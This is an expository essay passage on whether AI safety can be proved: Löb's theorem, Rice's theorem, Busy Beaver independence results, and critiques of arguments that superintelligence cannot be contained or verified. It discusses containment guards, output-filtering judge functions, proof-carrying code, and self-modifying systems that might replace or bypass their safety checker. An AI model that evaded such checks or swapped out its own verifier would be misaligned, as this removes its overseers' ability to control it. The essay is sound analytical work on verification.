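As with Gödel's sentence G, we can add the missing statement as an axiom. Let T1 be T plus the axiom that T is consistent. T1 proves that T's contradiction search never halts, and anyone who trusts T probably trusts T1 too. But if T1 is consistent, it can't prove that its own contradiction search never halts. We need T2 to prove that, where T2 is T1 plus the axiom that T1 is consistent, and so on.

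We can continue past the finite stages by combining T, T1, T2 and all the rest into one theory, then adding the axiom that this combined theory is consistent, and so on. Logicians number the stages with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite. The first infinite ordinal is ω, so the combined theory is stage ω and the next is stage ω + 1.

Turing studied such sequences, which he called ordinal logics, in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. He found that if a program never halts, some theory at stage ω + 1 proves that it doesn't. This seems to give us a proof of every true safety claim of this kind.

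The catch is that there are many ways to describe an infinite sequence of theories, and "stage ω + 1" stands for a different theory depending on the description. To prove that a program P never halts, we can choose a description that depends on P. We write another program that lists theories and runs P on the side. As long as P hasn't halted, it lists T, T1, T2 and so on. Let U be the combination of all the theories it lists, and let V be U together with the axiom that U is consistent. The listing program has one further instruction: if P ever halts, add V itself to the list. (The definition is circular, but harmlessly so, because a program can refer to its own text.)

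V proves that P never halts, as follows. Suppose P halts. Then V is on the list, so U includes all the axioms of V. One of these axioms is that U is consistent. U therefore proves its own consistency, so by the second incompleteness theorem U is inconsistent, which contradicts V's axiom that U is consistent. Therefore P never halts.

This is a valid proof from V's axioms, but it gives us no reason to believe its conclusion. If P really runs forever, then V is an ordinary theory at stage ω + 1, and its axioms are as trustworthy as the ones we started with. If P halts, V is inconsistent and proves everything, including the false statement that P runs forever. To know that we can trust V, we would already have to know that P never halts. Turing's theorem therefore shows that a suitable extension always exists, but not how to recognise one.

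Whether a safety property has a proof depends on the axioms, and the proof supports the property only as far as we have reason to accept those axioms. Stronger axioms can help when we have independent reasons to believe them. If an engineer adopts an axiom only because it implies that a boiler is safe, the resulting proof is no evidence that the boiler is safe.

### How small can an unprovable program be?

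The Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, gives a way to measure how complicated a program has to be before the usual axioms of mathematics fail to settle whether it halts. The busy beaver function in Bringsjord's argument counts the 1s that a halting machine leaves on its tape. A companion function, S(n), is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states and two symbols takes when it starts on a tape full of 0s.

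The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could determine whether any given n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that never halts.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that halts after that many steps in 1989. The difficult part was showing that any five-state machine that runs longer never halts. Allen Brady, who had determined S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

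The proof came from an online project called the Busy Beaver Challenge, whose contributors were mostly students and people who work with software. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but the contributors only had to examine 181,385,789 after leaving out variations that make no difference. They wrote programs called deciders, which return "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown" for a given machine (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025, *Turing machines deciders, part I*). Each decider recognises one type of endless behaviour. No decider can work for every machine, so the skill lies in writing deciders that cover large families of machines.

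Almost all the deciders in the final proof look for an invariant, which is a set of configurations that includes the starting one, that no step leaves, and that contains no halting configuration. As with the register, the set can be larger than necessary if that makes it easier to describe.

Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, eventually goes into a loop, but only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. At a billion steps a second, it would take around 10^35 years to reach the loop. People found structure in the machine's behavior and used it to prove that the machine loops. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

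The whole proof is formal, and the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) has checked it. Earlier work in the field was hard to verify. In his 1983 proof for four states, Brady read long printouts of the last machines' runs and reported that it "was determined to the author's satisfaction" that they never stop. The Coq proof also covers the four-state case. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter *TMBR* (2026) records that contributors completed a Lean version of the five-state proof in July 2026, after one of them used the AI model Claude to translate most of it.

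For machines with up to five states, then, every machine that never halts has a proof that it doesn't, and people have found one for each of them. At the other end of the scale are machines that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, can't settle. (Adding the axiom of choice makes no difference to which machines the theory can prove never halt.)

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit example, with 7,910 states. They based it on a statement about graphs by the logician Harvey Friedman, because they thought a machine that listed the theorems of ZFC would need many states. Their result depends on a theorem for which Friedman hasn't published a proof. Within the same month, Stefan O'Rear reduced the number to 748 with a machine that searches ZF directly for a contradiction.

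The record then fell slowly to 432 states in August 2025, and much faster in October 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists four new records that month, with 335, 254, 230 and 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine. The last three records have machine-checked proofs in Rocq, and their discoverers all used AI systems to help find the machine or formalise the proof.

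If ZF is consistent, the 215-state machine never halts, but ZF can't prove that it never halts. One byte is enough to record which state the machine is in, and everything else it needs to remember is on the tape. If we limit the tape to any fixed length, ZF can prove that the machine never finds a contradiction within that length.

Someone who knew the value of S(215) could settle the question by running the machine for that many steps, an observation that *Logical independence* credits to Oscar Cunningham. Peano arithmetic, although much weaker than ZF, could therefore prove ZF consistent if we added a single true axiom stating the value of S(215). As with Turing's ordinal logics, the right axiom exists, but nobody has a way to identify it.

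Stronger theories have such machines too. *Logical independence* lists one with 493 states for a theory that extends ZFC with an axiom about very large infinite sets. The smallest known machine designed specifically for Peano arithmetic has 372 states, but the 215-state machine is smaller and also works, because Peano arithmetic can't prove anything about it that ZF can't.

It is unclear whether every machine with 6 to 215 states that runs forever can be proved to do so. One machine with 25 states halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have tried to prove it since 1742. If it is true, this machine runs forever, but nobody knows a proof or whether the usual axioms are strong enough to prove it.

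Even six-state machines are hard to analyze. One halts after so many steps that writing the number down requires a tower of exponents 2^2^2... whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. A transcript of its run could never exist, so even proving that it halts requires using the structure of the run. In July 2026, nobody had yet determined whether the remaining 1,064 six-state machines halt. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for September reports that people were solving them faster, largely because they were using AI more.

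Some of the remaining machines are "cryptids", which have a compact mathematical description but which people still can't tell will halt or not. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built a system based on the AI model Gemini that found such descriptions for 11 six-state machines and proved them correct in Lean, according to the Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026). The descriptions resemble the Collatz problem, which asks whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. We still don't know whether any of the 11 machines halts.

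In 2020, Scott Aaronson conjectured that ZF set theory cannot determine S(20) and that Peano arithmetic cannot determine S(10). In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, written after the discoveries about six-state machines, he considered lowering his guess for set theory to around seven states.

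## Can an algorithm decide whether any given system is safe?

The people who determined S(5) used many deciders, each of which handles some kinds of endless behaviour and answers "unknown" for the rest. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out the single tool an engineer would prefer, one that reads any program and always answers "safe" or "unsafe" correctly. Several authors have drawn a much stronger conclusion from the theorem, that nobody can verify or contain advanced AI.

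### Rice's theorem

Suppose someone offers us a verifier for boiler programs. It reads any program and, after a finite time, tells us whether the program ever answers "shut" to a reading above 800. We choose an arbitrary Turing machine T and write a program that does the following with every reading:

1. Run T on a blank tape.
2. When T halts, answer "shut".

If T halts, this program violates the requirement. If T runs forever, the program never reaches step 2, so it never answers "shut". We could therefore use the verifier's verdict on the program to determine whether T halts. Since we can write such a program for any T, the verifier would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

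Safety remains undecidable even if we also require the answer "open" to every reading above 800, which rules out useless programs that never answer. If we change step 2 to "answer 'open'", the program meets the new requirement exactly when T halts.

Rice's theorem generalises this to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Let E be a program that never answers, whatever its input. If E lacks the property, we pick a program Q that has it and write a new program that runs T and then Q. The new program behaves like Q if T halts and like E if it doesn't, so it has the property exactly when T halts. If E has the property, we pick a Q that lacks it, and the new program then lacks the property exactly when T halts.

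The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether a Turing machine has at most 100 states, which Gumbau Mezquita notes a tool can easily determine. The theorem also doesn't cover questions about running time. For example, we can find out whether a program answers the reading 850 within a thousand steps by running it on that reading for a thousand steps.

Rice showed that no single algorithm can decide safety for all of the infinitely many programs. His theorem does not identify any particular program whose safety nobody can establish. For any one program, a correct algorithm trivially exists, because either "always print 'safe'" or "always print 'unsafe'" gives the right answer. We need a proof or a failing run to find out which.

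Similarly, no single sound proof system with checkable proofs can prove, for every program that runs forever, that it never halts. Calude and Thompson (2016), in *Incompleteness, Undecidability and Automated Proofs*, point out that the argument for this doesn't show which programs a system misses, and that some other sound system can settle any given case. As with Turing's ordinal logics, though, we may have no way to recognise the right system.

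### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) applies this construction to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. Its program runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then calls a routine named HarmHumans(). The program harms people exactly when T halts on I, so no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will do harm.

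This theorem is correct, but the conclusion that containment is impossible depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. Their definition requires a control strategy to stop every run that would harm people and allow every other run. A guard that blocks everything prevents all the harm and fails the definition only because it also blocks harmless runs. A more useful guard would allow the runs it can prove harmless and block the rest. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and anyone worried about a catastrophe would probably accept some unnecessary blocking.

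The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine. This assumption is meant to show that predicting one superintelligent program is as hard as predicting all programs. The reasoning has some merit, because an interpreter is a single program that runs whatever program it receives as input. If it can execute HarmHumans(), no algorithm can determine for every input whether the interpreter will do harm.

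But if we remove HarmHumans() from the interpreter's instructions and give it no other way to affect the world, it can still simulate every Turing machine, and a short proof shows that it never does harm. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on a similar fact. Their proof requires that running T be harmless in itself, which they justify by saying that a Turing machine is isolated from the external world. So a system that can run any program can still be provably safe. Safety is harder to prove when a system's useful actions are also harmful in some circumstances. Someone then has to specify those circumstances, which is difficult for reasons that have little to do with the halting problem.

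Alfonseca and colleagues reject formal verification for superintelligence because, they argue, it works only for restricted classes of programs, and superintelligent machines would be written in languages that can express any program. But such languages can also express simple programs, and writing the valve program in one would not make it harder to verify. Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that strict containment requires simulating the program, but the proof about 10^30 sequences of readings did not involve simulating any of them.

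They illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, noting that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. People have since resolved all of them.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made a similar point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), using the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. That program's behaviour is easy to predict, even though no procedure predicts the behaviour of every program. Likewise, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure settles every mathematical statement. CSER also answers the assumption that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs by arguing that engineers could design an AI not to. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program too, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out.

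Omohundro gives much the same answer when people bring up the halting problem. He says nobody needs to verify general software, because engineers can design their systems to be verifiable. This is a good reply to the impossibility argument, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to design a highly capable AI this way. The CSER response itself warns that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and that their unintended consequences could be a great source of risk.

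Other authors also infer impossibility from undecidability. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, treats the result of Alfonseca and colleagues as a proof that perfect containment is unattainable, and recommends managing risk and accepting a small rate of error. That may be good advice, but the halting problem doesn't support it, since it doesn't rule out proving a particular system safe. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will display undecidable behaviour. This is true of an interpreter in the sense that no algorithm answers every question about what it will do, though many of those questions may still be easy to answer.

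### Who verifies the verifier?

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, starts from the fact that verifiers make mistakes. We can trust a proof only as far as we trust whoever or whatever checked it. The checker might have a bug, so we need a second checker to check it, then a third, and so on. The chain usually ends with a person, whose reasoning nobody can verify. Yampolskiy concludes that complete certainty is impossible even in theory and that more checking only makes errors less likely. He argues that AI is unverifiable because an AI can serve as a verifier, and no verifier can be verified.

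The regress shows that we can't eliminate every possibility of error. But it applies to all proofs about all programs, so if "verified" means "certain beyond any possible error", nobody has ever verified a program. Yampolskiy uses the word less strictly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he says that people can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code and calls such a program safe in every sense. The regress therefore can't distinguish superintelligence, the worst case he chooses to analyse there, from tic-tac-toe.

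Yampolskiy quotes Gerwin Klein, a researcher in formal methods, who said that if a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, nobody can verify that it is safe, because nobody knows what it will do. However, a program can be unpredictable in one respect and predictable in another. A chess program may surprise its programmers with every move, but they can still prove that it never makes an illegal move if its last step is to play the chosen move only if it is on a list of legal moves.

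### Programs that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a given requirement. Like Turing, they describe a program that would defeat any supposed verifier by doing the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

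One solution is to build systems that are aligned from the start. Developers begin with a finite set of components that provably meet the alignment requirement and a finite set of ways to combine them that preserve it, so every system built this way also meets the requirement. The method can produce infinitely many aligned systems, but it excludes those that can't be built from the chosen components.

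Melo and colleagues also propose that AI systems should always halt, and claim that this makes alignment decidable. This is true if the input's length is limited, because we can then test every input, although doing so is usually impractical.

Without such a limit, the claim is false. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and does something forbidden if T has halted by then. Otherwise, it prints "fine" and stops. This program halts on every input, but it is safe only if T never halts. So no algorithm can decide which programs of this kind are safe.

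Ensuring that a system halts is also harder than one of Melo and colleagues' proposals suggests. They describe a utility function that subtracts a growing penalty for time, so that continuing to run eventually stops being worthwhile, and say this guarantees halting. The penalty gives a system a reason to halt if it maximises the function, but whether an AI pursues the objective its designers specified is the question they set out to answer. They also suggest a counter that stops the program after a fixed number of steps, which doesn't depend on the AI's objective. Language models already have such a limit when they generate text, but developers often put a model inside an agent, a program that calls the model repeatedly, and this outer loop needs its own limit.

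The paper's most practical proposal is a filter on the system's outputs. A "judge function" checks each output against the requirement before it leaves the system, and replaces any that fails with one known to be acceptable. On the boiler, the filter would change "shut" to "open" whenever the reading is above 800. The whole system then never gives the forbidden answer, whatever the program inside does. The program still has to halt, because the filter can't check an answer that never arrives, and the valve would stay shut.

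The filter takes some computing time, and the replacement outputs may be useless. Someone also has to write the judge function, which Melo and colleagues consider the main difficulty. If the function evaluates only one output at a time, it may miss harm that results from a series of outputs, each acceptable on its own.

### Arithmetic and self-modification

Besides his trilemma about verifiers, Gumbau Mezquita argues that any framework for reasoning about an AGI must contain Peano arithmetic (PA). First-order logic has a complete proof system, but he considers it too weak and writes that it "does not contain PA". Second-order logic is strong enough but has no complete proof system.

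This contrast is mistaken, because Peano arithmetic is a first-order theory, with induction only for properties that first-order formulas can express. Someone who uses it therefore still has a complete set of logical rules, although the theory itself is incomplete. Peano arithmetic leaves some true safety claims unproved, but the claim about a particular AI need not be one of them. He also describes an AGI as containing Peano arithmetic, which confuses a system with the theory people use to reason about it.

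His main result about self-modification concerns a fixed, computable rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, under certain conditions on the rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe). This is Rice's theorem applied to a more complicated property.

He infers that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can tell us whether its successor will be, but his own example is a counterexample. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and its successor answers only the input 0, so every safe program has an unsafe successor. No algorithm can decide whether the current program in the example is safe, but if we know that it is, we can always predict correctly that the next one won't be.

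The inference is correct for some other rules. Suppose "safe" means that a program answers "open" to the reading 850, and that its successor answers each reading as the old program answered the next higher one. A program could answer "open" to 850 immediately but run T before answering "open" to 851. That program is safe, but its successor is safe only if T halts.

An algorithm can certify lasting safety for some systems whose behaviour keeps changing, if the permitted changes are restricted. Suppose the boiler program can rewrite any part of itself except its first instruction, which outputs "open" for every reading above 800. No version of it will ever output "shut" for such a reading, even if its outputs for lower readings keep changing forever. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, but this applies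 only to systems without such restrictions, which designers don't have to build. He acknowledges that restricting the permitted changes in this way can avoid his theorem, though it somewhat limits self-improvement.

He also proves that for any verifier that accepts correct evidence, there is a changing system that is never safe but that the verifier certifies at every stage. In the proof, the verifier only observes the system's behavior on finitely many inputs, and the system behaves correctly on those and incorrectly on all others. This is a good reason not to rely on testing alone, but the proof doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the program, because such a verifier could find the instruction that treats the tested inputs differently.

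### Verifiers that may answer "unknown"

We can avoid the conflict with Rice's theorem by allowing a verifier to answer "unknown". Such a verifier is sound if it never reports an unsafe program as safe, and complete if it classifies every safe program as safe. Soundness alone is easy, since a verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound. It is harder to build a sound verifier that gives a definite answer often enough to be useful.

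A type checker is a verifier of this kind that many programmers use every day. It gives every expression in a program a type, such as "number" or "text", and rejects the program if an operation has the wrong type of input. For example, it rejects a program that multiplies the word "open" by 2.

A program that runs T and then multiplies "open" by 2 goes wrong only if T halts, so a type checker that rejected exactly the programs that go wrong would solve the halting problem. Real type checkers reject the program without trying to work out whether it ever reaches the faulty instruction. They would also reject the harmless instruction "if 2 + 2 = 5, multiply 'open' by 2". Programmers give up some programs that would have run without error, and in return they know that an accepted program never makes this kind of mistake.

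Static analysers, which examine a program without running it, can check more complicated properties. One simple method tracks the smallest and largest value each variable could have. Suppose the boiler program uses the reading x to look up a setting in a table whose entries are numbered from 0 to 1,023. The analyser finds that x is always between 0 and 1,023, which proves that the lookup is safe for every reading.

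Suppose instead that the program computes y = 1,023 − x and looks up entry x + y. Both x and y are between 0 and 1,023, so the analyser concludes only that x + y is between 0 and 2,046, and it warns that the lookup may go past the end of the table. In fact, x + y is always 1,023. The analyser's ranges don't record that y gets smaller as x gets larger.

A better analyser could keep track of this relationship, but it would need more time and memory. It would still miss infinitely many safe programs, as every sound analyser that always finishes must. If it missed only finitely many, adding them as a list of exceptions would turn it into the verifier that Rice's theorem rules out. So programmers sometimes have to rewrite a safe program or examine a false alarm themselves.

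Sanjit Seshia and Dorsa Sadigh, whom Yampolskiy quotes, expect verifying AI systems to require incomplete or unsound methods. An unsound method may call a dangerous program safe, while a sound but incomplete one may reject a useful program. If the program controls a boiler, wrongly rejecting it is much less serious than wrongly calling it safe.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, which lets someone run a program from a stranger without having to work out whether it is safe. The stranger has to supply the proof, and the user only checks it. The method has four steps:

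1. The user publishes a safety policy, which specifies what a program must not do and which axioms and rules a proof may use.
2. The supplier sends a program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The user's own software reads the program and works out exactly which statement needs a proof.
4. A proof checker tests whether the supplied proof establishes that statement. The user runs the program only if it does.

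For the table lookup that caused a false alarm, the supplier must prove that x + (1,023 − x) is between 0 and 1,023 for every reading x. This takes a line or two, since the sum is always 1,023. The user can then accept a program that the simple analyser would have rejected. If the program contains a loop, the supplier also sends an invariant that rules out anything the policy forbids, along with a proof that the loop preserves it. Finding a suitable invariant may take ingenuity, but checking the proof is routine.

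The user doesn't need to trust the supplier. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the user's software works out the statement that must be proved for the altered program. The user rejects the program unless the proof establishes that statement, and if it does, the altered program still obeys the policy. The user does have to trust the proof checker and the software that works out the statement. Yampolskiy's regress applies to both, but they can be far smaller than the programs they check.

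Rice's theorem is no obstacle to this procedure, which never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. But the user has to reject safe programs whose suppliers can't find a proof. Gumbau Mezquita points out that an AI under this procedure couldn't take safe actions whose proofs were too complex. A proof also guarantees only that the program won't do what the policy forbids.

Proof-carrying code also weakens his argument that supervising one AI with another leads to an endless regress. He claims that an adequate supervisor for an AGI must be an AGI too, because it has to represent everything the AGI might do. But a proof checker doesn't have to represent any of this, because it only checks the steps of a proof that the AGI supplies. Such a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code.

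The same method works for systems that modify themselves. Suppose a system installs a new version of itself only after a fixed checker accepts a proof that the new version obeys the policy. If the first version obeys the policy and the checker is sound, then every later version obeys it too, and nobody has to predict which versions the system will propose. Gumbau Mezquita denies that a series of certificates for individual versions can guarantee lasting safety, but here the rule for installing updates provides that guarantee.

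The system has to wait while the checker works, and it may have to give up improvements that it can't prove safe. The guarantee also requires that no update can change or bypass the checker. If the system can replace its checker, it has to establish that the new one is trustworthy, and Löb's theorem makes this difficult.

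## Can a system prove that its successor is safe?

An AI system that runs a boiler plant might follow a rule that allows an action only after the system finds a proof, in some theory T, that the action is safe. T contains Peano arithmetic and some axioms about the plant. One possible action is to install a successor, a better program that follows the same rule with the same theory.

The rule then requires a proof that installing the successor is safe. The system can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know what situations the successor will face or what proofs it will find. It needs a general argument:

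1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

The system can establish line 1 by reading the successor's program. But if T is consistent, T can't prove line 2 for all actions, even though the system already relies on T for everything it does.

### Löb's theorem

Let □P stand for "T proves P", which T can express because proofs have number codes. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T proves "if □P, then P", then T proves P. The proof relies on three facts about provability, the derivability conditions, which Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, states as follows:

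- **D1.** If T proves P, then T proves □P.
- **D2.** T proves that if □(P implies Q) and □P, then □Q.
- **D3.** T proves that if □P, then □□P.

Now suppose that T proves "if □P, then P".

1. There is a sentence L for which T proves "L holds if and only if □L implies P". (The construction is the same as for Gödel's sentence G.)
2. T proves "if □L, then □(□L implies P)". (From line 1, by D1 and D2.)
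3. T proves "if □L and □□L, then □P". (From line 2, by D2.)
4. T proves "if □L, then □□L". (D3.)
5. T proves "if □L, then □P". (From lines 3 and 4.)
6. T proves "if □L, then P". (From line 5 and the supposition.)
7. T proves L. (From lines 1 and 6.)
8. T proves □L. (From line 7, by D1.)
9. T proves P. (From lines 6 and 8.)

So if T proved line 2 of the system's argument for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including locking the relief valve shut. Substituting 0 = 1 for P gives the second incompleteness theorem, because "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" amounts to the statement that T is consistent.

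According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Detlefsen doubted that D3 is fully justified. D3 can fail in weak theories such as Robinson arithmetic, but Grobner notes that all three conditions hold for the standard definition of provability once a theory contains enough arithmetic, as T does.

The system can use a proof that its successor has already found, despite Löb's theorem. For any particular string n and sentence P, T proves "if n is a proof of P, then P". If n is a proof of P, then T proves P, and if it isn't, T can verify that by checking n. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) credits this observation to Gödel. When the successor hasn't found its proofs yet, "n is a proof" must become "there is a proof", and by Löb's theorem T proves "if there is a proof of P, then P" only when T proves P itself.

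### Weaker successors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A "tiling" agent approves successors of its own design, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The boiler system doesn't tile, because it can't approve a successor that is as good at proving things as it is.

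It could approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. T1, from the earlier discussion of stronger axioms, is T plus the axiom that T is consistent. Consistency is enough if "safe" is a behaviour claim about a program. When such a claim is false, some finite run violates it, and T can prove this from a transcript of the run. If T also proved the claim, T would be inconsistent. So T1 can prove that every behaviour claim T proves is true. (Other kinds of claim need a stronger axiom at each stage, to the effect that whatever T proves is true.)

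A system that uses T5 can therefore install a successor that uses T4, which can install one that uses T3, and so on down to T, where the series ends. The designers have to choose the number of generations in advance, and each generation can prove less than its parent, even though successors were meant to improve on their parents. A system that starts with T, T1, T2 and all the rest combined can give its successor any theory on the list, but that choice limits how many generations can follow. If it chooses T1000, there can be only a thousand more.

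Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also present an infinite descending sequence of theories. The following simplified version deals only with consistency. Let PA1, PA2 and so on extend Peano arithmetic (PA) just as T1, T2 and so on extend T. The nth theory in the sequence, A(n), is PA plus the axiom that if ZFC is inconsistent, and m is the smallest code of a contradiction in it, then PA(m − n) is consistent.

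If ZFC is consistent, each theory in this sequence proves that the next one is consistent. The proof in A(n) has two cases. If ZFC is consistent, then so is A(n + 1), because ZFC proves all the axioms of A(n + 1). Otherwise, some m is the smallest code of a contradiction in ZFC. A(n) proves that no number up to n is such a code, so m is larger than n, and the extra axiom of A(n) implies that PA(m − n) is consistent. PA(m − n) proves that m is the smallest code, and it has the consistency of PA(m − n − 1) as an axiom. It therefore proves everything that A(n + 1) proves, so A(n + 1) is also consistent.

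This is correct, but the boiler system's trust in its successor would then depend on an axiom about contradictions that we don't believe exist. The construction doesn't seem to explain why the successor deserves trust.

Benja Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism" lets every generation use the same theory. The theory includes a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified number, and the goal becomes "the boiler is safe for the next κ days". If κ is greater than 0, the theory lets the system infer from the provability of a statement about κ that the same statement is true of κ − 1. The system can then argue that the successor it installs today will keep the boiler safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow, which makes κ days including today. Löb's theorem doesn't undermine this reasoning because the theory can't prove that κ is greater than 0. However, no generation can prove that the boiler will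 be safe forever.

### Belief in place of proof

People who trust their own future judgement usually expect it to be right without having proof, and they change their minds if it turns out badly. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and co-authors, gives a mathematical version of this kind of trust.

A logical inductor is a program that assigns a probability to every sentence of a theory and revises the probabilities each day, as another program lists more of the theory's theorems. We can read the probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The prices must prevent any efficient trading program from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. "Logical Induction" gives an algorithm that meets this requirement. In the long run its prices are well calibrated, because some trader could exploit any pattern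 of overpricing or underpricing.

Self-trust follows from the same requirement. Suppose that today's price of a sentence, conditional on its future price being above 95 cents, is only 60 cents. A trader could buy now and sell at the higher price whenever the condition is met. Since no trader can keep doing this, a logical inductor comes to assign a probability of at least about 95% to any sentence, given that it will later assign that sentence a probability above 95%. This holds even if it currently assigns the sentence a low probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that a logical inductor doesn't expect its future beliefs to err in any particular direction.

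The self-trust theorem avoids the paradox that a sentence like L could cause by giving the inductor only limited-precision access to its future probabilities. Consider a sentence that says its own future probability will be below 50%. If that probability is exactly 50%, the sentence is false, so the inductor correctly does not defer to its future belief. But given only that the future probability will be extremely close to 50%, the inductor assigns the sentence a probability of about 50%.

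The theorem is about the long run and doesn't specify when self-trust begins. The algorithm is also much too slow to use. Over many generations, a high probability of safety is weaker than a proof. If each of a hundred successors independently has a 1% chance of making a disastrous mistake, the chance that none of them does is about 37%.

Approving a successor requires trusting how it will act as well as what it will believe. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities, but note that he didn't show that such agents tile. They sketch some tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

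### Is consistency provable after all?

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, denies that Gödel's second theorem makes a system's consistency unprovable within that system. Logicians express consistency with the formula "for all x, x is not a code of a proof of 0 = 1". In some models of arithmetic, x can be one of the extra objects that come after all the ordinary numbers. These objects don't code real proofs, so in *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) considers the formula stronger than the claim Hilbert wanted to prove. He prefers an infinite list of statements, or scheme: 0 is not a code of a proof of 0 = 1, 1 is not a code of such a proof, and so on.

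PA proves each item on the list by a calculation, but that isn't a consistency proof, because covering the whole list would take infinitely many calculations. Artemov's *selector proof* is a finite object that covers them all. It consists of a program that produces a PA proof of the nth item when given n, along with a proof in PA that the program always succeeds. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), his main paper on the subject, points out that a machine can check whether something is a selector proof.

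The simplest example uses the theory that combines PA, PA1, PA2 and the rest. Any derivation in it uses finitely many axioms, so it is also a derivation in one of those theories, say PA7. The consistency of PA7 is an axiom of the combined theory, so the derivation can't end in 0 = 1. PA itself needs a different argument. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each level of complexity there is a formula that defines truth up to that level. Given a derivation, the selector finds its most complex formula and chooses a truth definition that covers it. It then shows that the axioms in the derivation are true, that the rules preserve truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true.

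*Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), a survey, accepts that the work vindicates Hilbert's programme to some extent. Grobner extends the work to ZF. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but Chow (2019), in *Forward*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, saw no new philosophical insight in it. Logicians already knew that for each finite set of ZF's axioms, ZF proves that the set has a model.

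In the same discussion, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (Heck, 2019) showed that a theory much weaker than PA can prove that every item on such a list is provable, even for the inconsistent theory PA + "0 = 1". Take any theory T that includes Robinson arithmetic, and any number n. If T is consistent, n doesn't code a contradiction, and T can prove this, the nth item on the list, by calculation. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including the nth item.

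Artemov answered that Heck had misunderstood him, since he had already rejected this notion of consistency in his paper. Heck replied that Artemov's only objection to it there was that the argument assumed PA to be sound, and that Heck's own version didn't assume this. Artemov now requires that a selector come from a genuine mathematical argument that no derivation ends in a contradiction, which excludes the trick with inconsistent theories. He concedes that this requirement relies on informal judgement, but points out that the usual account does too, because it has to exclude Rosser's contrived consistency formula, which PA can prove.

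That seems a fair reply about what mathematicians should count as a consistency proof. It is less helpful for a machine that has to approve successors, because the machine can check only the formal part, which both consistent and inconsistent theories can supply. Gadsby takes no side in the philosophical dispute, but shows exactly what the formal part establishes. A theory T has a selector proof that another theory W is consistent if and only if T proves "if T is consistent, then so is W". When W is T itself, this condition holds trivially.

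Artemov claims that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. But the boiler system needs line 2 as a general statement before the successor has found any proofs. Selector proofs add no new theorems to PA, and Artemov says explicitly that they don't yield the general statement. Löb's theorem blocks the step from "T proves each case" to "each case is true".

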